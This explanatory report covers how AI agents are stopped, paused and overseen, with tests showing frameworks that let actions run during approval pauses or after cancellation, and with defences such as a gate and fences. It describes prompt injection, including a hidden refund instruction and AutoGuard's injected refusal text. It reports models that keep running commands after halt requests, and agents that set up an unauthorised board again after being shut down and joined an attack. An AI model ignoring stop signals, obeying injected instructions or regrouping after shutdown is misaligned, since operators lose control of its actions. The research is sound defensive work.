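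A documented control can still fail in use. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes cases where the reviewer was asked to take over but couldn't, sometimes because the interface had frozen. A takeover button is of little use if it fails when the agent is stuck, though one review can't show how often this happens.

### Tasks that continue after the user leaves

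Closing the tab or the laptop usually stops an agent that runs in the user's own browser, but it may not stop one that runs in a remote browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, runs on OpenAI's computers and continues after the user closes the conversation or turns off their phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

Google's Gemini Spark agent can start a task in the user's Chrome browser and continue it in a remote one if the user's device becomes unavailable. Closing the laptop to stop Spark may therefore only move the task to a browser the user can't see.

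Spark also has two Stop buttons that do different things. The one in Chrome's side panel stops Gemini from browsing in that browser, but Gemini then tries to continue the task, possibly with the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box. A user who has just seen a duplicate booking is unlikely to know the difference. Labeling the first button "Stop using this browser" would describe what it does.

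*Scheduled actions* are riskier still, because the agent starts them without the user. On the help page for a related agent, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google warns that users may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. It advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive. Some tasks in the remote browser may still require confirmation, but Google doesn't promise that all of them will.

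A confirmation request protects an absent user better than a Stop button, because the agent has to wait until the user responds. If the hotel agent had needed approval to cancel the old booking, the user could have closed the laptop after the second submission and still had the old room in the morning. The protection disappears if the agent treats silence as consent, or if the user has already given standing permission.

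### Stop controls across 30 products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. Four others had no documented way to do so, although their agents could work on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, an administrator's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An administrator may hesitate to do either to halt one faulty booking, because it would also interrupt other work.

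Ten products showed detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its reasoning. Six showed only a summary of the reasoning, without details of the tools used. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

The Index has eight fields per product on safety, evaluation and social impact, 240 in total, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. For the five browser agents, 24 of 40 fields were empty. An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard was absent. They worked from public information and companies' replies, and didn't test whether the controls worked.

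The AI Agent Index's paper, for example, describes Comet as giving users no way to be involved during a task, while the Index's online entry lists an option to pause or stop the agent at any time. Both could be true if users could stop Comet but not steer it. However, the November 2025 update reportedly let users give further guidance during a task and made Comet pause before purchases. That update came before the Index's cutoff of 31 December, so the paper's description was probably already out of date.

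Several products have changed since then. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser. It also scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Both ChatGPT agent and Atlas were in the Index. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention such a mode, and says a main benefit is that users can leave the agent working. The Index's totals describe agents at the end of 2025, so they can't show how many of today's agents have a working Stop button.

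### Confirmation fatigue

The more often an agent asks for approval, the less carefully people tend to read the requests. This is called *confirmation fatigue*. After approving ten harmless clicks, a user may approve the eleventh out of habit, even if it places an order. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, calls this fatigue a security vulnerability. Ou cites a guide by the software company Rippling that warns of attackers who flood reviewers with alerts to overload them.

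The figures Ou cites for the size of the problem come from computer security. In 2023, the security company Vectra reported that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. This makes it plausible that users also tire of agents' requests, but the 67% rate doesn't apply to them. Users face far fewer requests. They also have to answer each one before the task can continue, and the quickest answer is usually "yes", whereas an analyst can leave an alert unanswered.

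Ou also cites an experiment closer to agent use, which compared different times for asking users to confirm. Asking partway through, just before irreversible steps, reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming everything or only the final result. These results on speed and preference support asking less often, but they don't show how often people noticed a wrong date or a duplicate order.

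**Asking less often** is the simplest remedy. Ou describes a common approach in which agents read pages without asking, log changes that are easy to reverse, and ask before payments or permanent deletions. One company's target is to refer 10% to 15% of decisions to a person, which would mean three or four requests in a task of 30 decisions. For the hotel task, asking before each submission and the cancellation would be enough.

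Asking the user less often depends on classifying actions correctly. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but its specification warns that software should not rely on these labels for security because nobody has verified them. For clicks on an ordinary website, the harness has to guess from the page whether a button has an effect. Claude's automatic mode also asks less often, but if its safety check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step. The user then gets more requests when something may be wrong, and has to notice that they are no longer routine.

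**Grouped review** lets the user decide on several actions together. Chrome asks the user to approve a plan, and Gemini Agent has "Confirm all" and "Decline all" buttons. Ou describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which the agent lists the operations it expects to need and a person approves the list. A list is quicker to review than separate requests, but the user approves it before knowing what will happen. For example, both hotel submissions would seem to fit the sensible plan "Book the new room, then cancel the old one". The approval therefore needs limits that software can enforce, such as one booking and a maximum of €250. Ou recommends combining plan approval with automatic checks that halt the agent if it departs from the plan.

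Clearer previews make each request easier to judge. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a request that appears just before ChatGPT sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The request shows what ChatGPT will send, where and why. A preview for a booking could show the date, the price and the cancellation terms.

Those details would be correct for the second hotel submission, and the user would probably still approve it. The request would also have to mention the earlier attempt: "The first booking may have gone through. Submit another one?" The harness can only give that warning if its action record marks the first outcome as unknown.

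### Changing an instruction during a task

A user may want to correct an agent and let it continue instead of stopping it. InterruptBench, the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, measures how well agents handle such corrections. It uses the 165 human-checked tasks of WebArena-Lite, which are set on imitation websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each task as an incomplete or incorrect request followed by a user message, and the researchers checked the messages by hand. Each message is an *addition* (such as the starting point of a journey), a *revision* of something the user got wrong, or a *retraction* of a detail or restriction.

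Zou and colleagues first ran each task without the message to see how many actions the agent took. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. They counted a run as successful if the agent achieved what the user finally wanted.

The table shows results for additions, then for a separate test in which users sent several messages of different kinds. The scores without a message come from the paper's counts of successful runs.

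| Model | No message | After an addition | Separate test: one message | Separate test: three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 21% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 23% | 12% | 14% |

For revisions, the three Claude models succeeded in 37% to 54% of tasks, but they almost always failed without the correction. Retractions mainly helped agents finish sooner. They made less difference to the final success rate, because agents often reached the right result without the message.

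Each message contained information that the task required, so agents that received fewer messages had less to work with. The higher scores after three messages therefore don't mean that interruptions themselves help agents. DeepSeek's score fell by one task between the second and third messages, from 21.2% to 20.6%. The paper is from April 2026, so current models may do better than those it tested.

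An agent can acknowledge a user's correction without applying it to the website. In one example, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey would start at a place called Randyland. In the unsuccessful run, the agent was able to acknowledge the new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" field, so it answered for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and calculated the route again.

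A retraction in InterruptBench withdraws part of a request and the agent is still supposed to finish the rest, so the benchmark doesn't test stopping. To adapt to a retraction, the model has to understand the message, work out which earlier steps are now wrong and choose new actions. A Stop button doesn't depend on any of this, because the harness only has to refuse further actions, whatever the model outputs. It can therefore work even if the model has misunderstood the task or is following a hidden instruction on a page.

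A user who types "stop" into the chat may not get that protection. If the harness passes the word to the model as an ordinary message, stopping depends on the model interpreting it correctly, and the scores above give little reason to rely on that. A test of stopping would also need to count the actions that ran after the request and check whether any had an effect, rather than check whether the agent reached the user's new goal.

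## What happens to actions under way when an agent is stopped

A Stop button can make the harness refuse further actions, but it may not be able to stop an action that has already started. In the hotel example, the stop was assumed to take effect immediately. In practice, the harness may have already sent the booking form when the user presses Stop, or a part of the harness that never receives the stop signal may submit the form afterwards. *Cancellation* is a request to end running work. It doesn't prove that the work has ended, so an agent can display "Stopped" and still book a room a few seconds later.

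### Four guarantees that users expect

Agent software offers several ways to interrupt a task. It can wait for approval, accept a rejection, or end the run on request or after a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. The tests concern *gated* actions, which are those that a developer wants such a control to hold back. Khan breaks down what users expect into four guarantees:

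1. While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the harness reports that a run has stopped or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

All four guarantees apply at the commit point, so an agent can keep computing after a stop without breaking them, as long as it changes nothing outside itself. Developers of agent software don't formally promise these guarantees. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as a description of one approval feature as pausing the whole workflow.

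The table shows three ways to break the guarantees, using the hotel task with invented times.

| Time | Two actions run in parallel | A step restarts from its beginning | A worker thread ignores the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent asks for approval to move the stay and, in parallel, starts cancelling the old booking | The agent books the new room, then asks for approval to cancel the old booking | A worker thread starts submitting the booking form |
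| 1 s | The hotel cancels the old booking | The run waits | The thread waits for a slow page |
| 20 s | The user rejects the move | The user approves | The user presses Stop, and the harness displays "Stopped" |
| 21 s | The agent makes no new booking | The step restarts and books the new room again | The thread submits the form, and the hotel accepts it |
| Result | No room | Two new rooms | A new room after the stop |
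| Guarantees broken | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, the developer expected the whole run to pause, but only the branch that asked for approval did. The other branch finished before the user saw the request, so no one could have rejected the move in time.

In the second case, the harness resumes a paused step by running it again from the start, so anything the step did before it asked for approval happens again.

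A *worker thread* is a part of a program that runs alongside the main part, so that a slow operation doesn't block everything else. In the third case, the stop ended the main part of the run but didn't interrupt the worker thread.

### Tests of six agent frameworks

An agent framework is a library that developers use to build a harness. Khan tested six open-source frameworks without using a model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Each test was a very small program that used ordinary functions in place of the agent's steps and a log entry in place of an effect. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

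| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action after approval | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but reports the timeout late |
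| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action go ahead during the pause, so a later rejection came too late to stop it. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks are only four independent designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so the feedback can't prevent the action.

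The other columns show that some of these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks keep the results of completed work, so they don't repeat it after an approval. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the tool has finished and had its effect, so the user waits past the deadline.

Whether cancellation works can depend on details that a user never sees. In LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK, cancellation worked for tools written so that Python can interrupt them, but not for the same kind of tool on a worker thread. In LangGraph.js, it failed even without a worker thread, because JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of operation from outside. The framework acknowledged the cancellation, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards.

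Khan then tested whether the first failure occurred only in hand-written tests, using a program to generate 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval gate and one to three actions with effects. LangGraph runs steps in rounds, and steps in the same round can run in parallel. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the other 694 did. Of these, 363 came after the gate and 331 were on parallel branches but in a later round. LangGraph evidently finishes the round that contains the gate and then waits. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this failure by placing every risky action after the gate that should control it.

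Developers sometimes recommend moving agents to software made for long-running business processes. Khan ran the same tests on one such system, Temporal. It didn't repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still went ahead while the run waited for approval. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that a pause in one branch holds the others, so this behavior is consistent with it. Cancellation reached a running action only if that action regularly reported back to Temporal. Switching to Temporal therefore solves only the problem of repeated actions.

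Khan tested particular releases of the frameworks, and their developers may have changed them since. The study is a preprint by a single author, but Khan has made the test programs available, and each test is small enough for another developer to check.

### How often a real model triggers the failure

The parallel failure can happen only when an agent proposes several actions at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each involving one consequential action and some harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o proposed the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task, and in one cleanup task GPT-4o proposed both together in 75% of runs.

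Khan next took three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and connected four models to LangGraph:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model proposed the pattern, the action took effect before anyone could decide. GPT-4o produced similar totals on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

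The total of 215 depends on how Khan built the test. The models had proposed one consequential action and some lookups. The test program then put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch, which made a violation almost certain. If a harness attaches the pause to the consequential action itself, only the lookups in the same proposal should go ahead. The live runs confirm the framework behavior seen in the tests without a model, but they don't show that 18% of real approval requests fail.

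The risk is greater when an agent proposes two consequential actions at once and only one of them has its own gate. Khan looked for this in τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o accounted for 52 of those 71 turns and proposed two or more changes together in nine of them. Claude never did.

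Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that clearly call for two changes, such as releasing new software and notifying people about it, and it proposed both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes. Moving a hotel stay also takes two changes, a booking and a cancellation. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may be more or less likely to propose changes together.

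An attacker can also make the pattern more likely. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's message, GPT-4o proposed the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Claude did so in seven and a Gemini model in none.

Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly describe one of these failures, including repeated actions and a workflow that ran to completion after it was cancelled. Some of the reports describe faults in how a framework handles several approval pauses at once, but none describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding. People may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool. There is good evidence that the frameworks allow this failure, but almost none about how often users experience it.

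### A gate that checks every action

If an action that needs approval runs alongside others, a developer has three options. The harness can run all actions with effects one at a time, which slows the agent. It can let the others go ahead while that action waits for approval. Or it can require every action to get permission from something outside the framework's own schedule immediately before taking effect. Khan chose the last option and built SoundGate, a small separate program that grants or refuses this permission.

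Every request to the gate contains a run number and an idempotency key, an identifier for the action that stays the same if the step restarts. The gate keeps lists of stopped runs and of released, rejected and waiting actions. When a request arrives, it goes through these checks in order:

1. If the run is on the list of stopped runs, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
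3. If a person has rejected this action for this run, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, add the action to the released list and let it go ahead.

When the user presses Stop, the gate adds the run to the list of stopped runs and drops all its actions that are waiting for approval. When somebody approves a waiting action, the gate checks again that the run hasn't stopped before releasing the action.

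The check for stopped runs is a *fence*. It refuses any action from a stopped run at the point where the action would take effect, even if the framework failed to end the work. In the hotel task, the forgotten worker thread may still send a request to submit the form, but the fence refuses it because it contains run number 7, which is on the list of stopped runs. If the user starts the task again as run 8, the new run can act immediately while the old thread stays blocked.

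The other checks cover the other two cases in the timeline. If the developer has marked the request to cancel the old booking as needing approval, the gate holds it until the user decides. The user rejects the request, so the gate never releases it. When the restarted step tries to book the new room again, the gate refuses the duplicate because its key matches the earlier request's.

The gate has to check and update its lists as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of a request could both pass the duplicate check before the gate recorded either of them. Even simple rules like these are easy to get wrong. Khan found in testing that an early version could release one waiting action twice. Khan later proved the rules correct for a mathematical model of the gate, then compared the real program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no difference.

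With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. In tests with all six frameworks, the gate also blocked every type of violation Khan had found in them.

### What the gate can't do

The gate can't stop an action that it has already released. If the user presses Stop while the form is on its way to the hotel, the booking may appear a second later. The fourth guarantee then holds only if the harness waits for the result of every released action before it reports the stop. An accurate display would first show "Stopping" and then "Stopped, but one booking may have gone through".

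The duplicate check has a drawback too, because it can block a retry that is needed. After the hotel's page timed out, the gate would have blocked the agent's second submission, which would have prevented the extra room. It would also have blocked that submission if the first had never reached the hotel. Somebody therefore has to find out whether the first submission arrived before trying again.

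If the harness creates a new key each time a step restarts, the gate can't detect the repeat. If two different bookings share a key, the gate refuses the second one. Khan considers this the safer mistake because the user sees a refusal rather than ending up with a room they didn't want.

A fence on one run also doesn't stop other runs. After OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board in July 2026, staff halted the experiments and wiped the storage the agents were using. As Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) recount in *AIRLOCK*, newly started agents built another board within two days, and about 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To stop a whole group of agents, an operator has to prevent new runs too, or withdraw the credentials they share.

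### The condition that every action passes the gate

All of Khan's claims for the gate depend on every action with an effect passing through it, a condition known in computer security as *complete mediation*. A developer meets this condition by wrapping each tool in code that submits the action to the gate and runs the tool only after a release. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, and the framework itself needs no changes. Finding every tool in a large program is much more work, and a single forgotten tool can run without passing through the gate.

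Khan provides a program that searches the source code for tools called without the gate, although it can't find all of them. Khan also provides operating-system rules that let a tool's process connect only to the gate. If a developer forgets to route a tool through the gate, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the internet, so the developer learns of the mistake before it causes an unwanted effect. These rules cover only network connections, so files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

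The condition is harder to meet for an agent that clicks through websites. Its browser must reach the hotel's site, so an operating-system rule can't block every connection except the one to the gate. The harness could ask the gate before each click, but, as with approval requests, it would have to guess which clicks have an effect. A page's code may also send data later without another click, for example when a form autosaves. Khan tested structured tools, which the harness calls directly, so the results apply better to those tools than to clicks.

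The gate's delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model or a web page. A request took about 0.05 milliseconds on the same computer when the gate kept its lists only in memory. Saving each decision to disk, so that the lists survive a crash, raised this to 7–11 milliseconds in most tests. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The conversations took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. The sample is too small to show whether the gate affects how many tasks an agent completes.

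If the gate fails, the agent must not act. A broken gate therefore halts every action that has effects, which is reasonable for bookings and payments but would annoy users if it happened often. An action can also wait indefinitely if nobody answers. Khan solves this with a timer that rejects the action after a set period.

### Cancellation in protocols and frameworks

According to Khan, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles connections, finding tools and permission to use them, but doesn't check whether a stopped run may still act. A developer could add this check by putting the gate between the agent and its MCP tools.

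A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets a developer cancel individual tasks. LangGraph can interrupt a whole workflow or return it to a *checkpoint*, a saved earlier state. Zhan and colleagues compared these controls in workflows where one agent produced a faulty result that other agents could read before an alert. They counted how many runs had no further effects based on the faulty result after the alert, and measured how much unaffected work the agents did not have to redo.

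| Control | Runs without a faulty effect after the alert | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty result | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | Not given |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
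| Airlock: pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its result and went on to act on it. Cancelling everything worked but discarded all the unaffected work. Returning to a checkpoint prevented new faulty effects, but LangGraph then reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. For an agent that makes bookings, such repeats could be as harmful as the original fault.

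LangGraph's cancellation looks better in Zhan and colleagues' tests than in Khan's, but the tests were different. Zhan and colleagues looked for actions based on faulty data, while Khan cancelled a run during a slow operation on a worker thread, so a control can pass one test and fail the other.

Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent has read which result and uses this record to decide what to stop. Just before an action takes effect, a gateway rechecks whether it is allowed, and the gateway can't process a stop command during that check. It therefore either logs an action before the stop or refuses it afterwards. When the gateway confirms a stop, it includes its current position in the log, and Airlock doesn't report success until its central controller has read the log up to that point. This largely solves the problem of reporting a stop too early, because the operator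 can see which actions got through before the stop.

In 161 runs with language models and real lamps in a smart-home setup, the gateway held back 704 lamp commands, and none of them switched a lamp. In the main experiments, though, the slowest 1% of stop commands to the busiest location took more than two seconds, and an action may take effect in that time. In a stress test with 63 simulated locations, logs reached the controller up to 90 seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had faulty effects after the alert. Airlock didn't wrongly report success in any of those 22 runs. The comparison gives Airlock an advantage, since its developers designed the workflows and wrote the software that connected A2A and LangGraph to them.

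WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that would let websites offer agents tools, such as a "book a room" function on a hotel's site. Neither Khan nor Zhan and colleagues tested WebMCP, so their results don't show whether an agent can cancel a WebMCP call that has already started.

Khan's results for LangGraph.js suggest that developers should look at how a site's tool handles a cancel signal. If the tool runs as JavaScript in the page, the signal can't interrupt it by force, so the site's own code has to check for the signal before it sends the booking. The safest place for a fence would be the hotel's server, which could refuse a booking from a run that the agent's provider had reported as stopped. This would also block an action that the agent's side had released just before the stop, but websites and agent providers would have to agree on how to exchange run numbers.

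### Stop messages that turn out to be false

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions a harness developer has to make and proposes a test for each. One of them is what Stop should do. After a stop, the harness should start no new tool or model requests, withdraw any open approval requests, stop any helper agents, and give the model only true information about the interrupted work.

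Joshi tested this on Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, using scripted replies in place of a real model. In three runs, the agent started a 30-second command, and Joshi pressed the keys for stopping a program four seconds later. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but each time the command continued in the background and took full effect. The harness waited for it to finish and then exited with the code for success. The harness made no new model request after the stop, so the stop had ended the agent's loop but not the running command.

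A time limit failed in a similar way. In one run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to completion and kept the task open for 45 seconds.

These false reports can do more damage than the late effect alone. As with a timed-out booking logged as "failed", the model may repeat the action, and the user has no reason to check whether it took effect. In another test, Joshi killed the whole program during a command and then restarted it. The command ended with the program in all three runs, and Crewroom correctly reported to the model that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. Killing the program was therefore more effective at ending the command than an ordinary stop, and the resulting report was more accurate.

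The tests involved commands on a computer and no websites, and Joshi built the harness and judged the results. Crewroom isn't publicly available, so others can't repeat the tests. The tests do show that Khan's cancellation failure can occur in a complete harness as well as in a minimal test program. One person's use over about three weeks suggests that users stop agents fairly often, as Crewroom logged 40 stops by the user and 320 completed turns.

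Ending a local command properly means ending every process it started. In 15 of 88 test runs, some of these processes were still running one second after Crewroom exited. For a browser agent, even ending every local process isn't enough, because the hotel's server continues to handle any request it has already received.

Joshi recommends testing Stop at each stage of a run: before a request goes to the model, during its reply, while an approval request is open, during an action and while the harness waits to retry. Some of these tests need around 30 repetitions because the failure depends on exact timing. The tester then checks that no new action started and no process is still running. A developer testing a booking agent would also have to check the site's own list of bookings a minute or two after the stop, when any late submission should have appeared.

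## Stops imposed by websites and credential issuers

Stop buttons, gates and harness fences are all on the agent's side, and the tests by Khan and Joshi show that they can fail. When they do, the hotel can still refuse the agent's requests, and the issuer of the agent's credentials can withdraw them, whether or not the agent cooperates. A website can also ask an agent to stop, which takes little effort but works only if the model complies.

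### The Recuse signal

Many websites publish a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a similar convention for AI agents that are connecting to a server or already working on it.

The server sends a *Recuse signal*, a line of text that starts with the word RECUSE and a version number. The line contains one of four instructions and can include a reason, a link to the operator's policy and an identifier for later audits. A short explanation in plain language follows the line. An agent that receives an unknown instruction should treat it as a refusal of access.

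A server that accepts typed commands can send the same instruction to stop in its login message or add it to a command's output. A website could send it in an HTTP header called X-Recuse, which is separate from the page's text. Munirathinam defined this header but didn't test it. Most browser agents' models would probably never receive the header, so the harness would have to check for it.

Munirathinam doesn't present the signal as a security control. A malicious agent can ignore it, and a malicious website could send it to make a legitimate agent abandon its task.

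### How agents responded to the signal

Munirathinam tested the signal on agents that logged in to a server to do harmless, read-only jobs.

| Instruction | What the agent should do | What the tested agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Leave and tell its operator | Four models left in 55% to 100% of runs |
| Throttle | Continue slowly | Continued at their usual pace |
| Warn | Continue and mention the warning | Continued without mentioning it |
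| Halt | Stop a task already under way | Two OpenAI models never stopped; Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs |

For the first three instructions, the agents had to check the free disk space. When the server signaled that access was denied, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each left in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B registered the signal in only three runs and didn't leave in any of them. Without a signal, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the signal almost certainly caused them to leave.

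An agent's instructions may also conflict with the signal. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five runs, but it continued in four of five when told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code still left when told this. Continuing is reasonable if the authorisation is real, but an attacker could make the same claim.

In the halt test, the agents had to run several commands and summarise the server's condition. After the first or second command, they received an instruction to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of these runs, the instruction appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing the job.

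Munirathinam later repeated the test with the halt request in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. An agent that runs its two remaining commands, both harmless, and then reports the halt may be finishing up rather than defying the request. In the hotel example, though, finishing up would mean cancelling the old booking.

A harness can stop an agent without relying on the model. Munirathinam built one that searches every tool result for the halt signal and ends the agent's loop if the signal is there. Across six models, it stopped all 120 runs that had a signal and none of the 60 that didn't. When the same models had to decide for themselves, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. The harness's perfect score is a test of the engineering, since ordinary code ends the loop whatever the model outputs.

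If such a harness accepts the stop signal anywhere in a page's text, somebody could stop agents that visit the page by posting the signal in a hotel review. Accepting it only from the HTTP header would be safer, since a reviewer can't normally change the site's headers.

None of these experiments used web pages. The harness test used a simulated task, and the others used server logins. Most of the models are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current browser agent would respond to a hotel's request.

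### AutoGuard: page text that makes malicious agents refuse

Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, describe a request to stop aimed at agents whose users want to do harm. Their system, AutoGuard, defends a website by prompt injection. It adds text to a page that leads the agent to recognise its task as harmful and refuse to continue. The text is normally invisible to people but is in the page's code, which many agents read.

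AutoGuard uses trial and error to find text that makes an agent refuse a harmful task. One language model writes a candidate, a test agent attempts a harmful task on a page that contains it, and another model judges whether the agent refused. If the agent didn't refuse, the first model revises the text. AutoGuard stores successful texts in a library.

An algorithm then searches the library for the text that works against the widest range of agents. In each of 500 rounds, it tests one text against several models and ten kinds of *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It gives more weight to success in difficult cases and gradually favours the texts that do best.

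Lee and Park tested the result on three imitation websites. The agents had to collect personal data, write divisive comments about the news or search a site for security weaknesses.

| Text on the page | Agent explicitly refused | Agent achieved the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 78% |
| Plain warning | 22.3% | 71.1% |
| AutoGuard | 80.9% | 9.1% |

Some agents failed without refusing. GPT-5.1, for example, refused only 37% of the security searches with AutoGuard but completed none of them. Lee and Park made the text visible for an agent that also used screenshots. The agent's success rate fell from 94% to 0% for collecting personal data, but only from 88% to 48% for divisive comments.

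An attacker who expects such a defence can have a second model remove suspicious text from each page first. This raised the success rate to 79% for personal data and 84% for comments. It also made each page about a third more expensive to process and tripled the delay, which might deter an attacker with thousands of pages to process.

AutoGuard also stops agents that a website may want to admit. On WebArena, a set of ordinary web tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1% to 4.4% when the pages contained AutoGuard's text. A gentler version of the text caused no significant drop, but malicious agents refused less often. Lee and Park suggest using the stronger text only on sensitive pages, such as member directories.

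Text meant to make the agent refuse would be a poor way to prevent the duplicate hotel booking. The agent was doing what an ordinary guest had asked, so its safety training gave it no reason to refuse. If the text were strong enough to stop the agent, the hotel would probably also lose genuine bookings.

### Sessions, rate limits and renewed logins

A website can use several ordinary security measures to try to force an agent to stop. These measures predate AI agents, and each leaves a different gap.

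**Ending the session** makes the login token in the browser useless, so the agent's next request leads to the login page instead of the booking form. Because the agent shares the guest's session, the guest is logged out too. Some sites use tokens that their servers accept until they expire, without checking a central list. Those sites need a list of withdrawn tokens. Otherwise, the agent can continue for minutes or hours.

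An agent with access to a password manager may sign in again after its session ends. Someone who ends a session to stop an agent should therefore also remove the agent's permission to use the saved password.

**A rate limit** restricts how many requests an account or network address can make in a given period. The site refuses further requests and may state when the visitor can try again. In the hotel example, a limit of one booking per account per minute would have blocked the second submission, which came 36 seconds after the first. It would also have blocked a parent booking two rooms for a family. A typical limit, set to stop hundreds of requests a minute, would have allowed both submissions. An agent can get past a rate limit by waiting and retrying, so the limit only delays a repeated mistake.

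**A renewed login** requires the user to prove their identity again before a sensitive action, even if the session is still valid. If the hotel required a fingerprint before cancelling a booking, the agent would have to wait for the guest. A code sent by email is weaker, since an agent with access to the guest's inbox may read it. Many sites don't ask again for several minutes after a successful check, so a second submission could go through in that time. Tying the check to one booking would prevent this.

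Renewed logins can also cause confirmation fatigue, so the prompt should display the action that the user is about to allow.

### Revoking an agent's tokens

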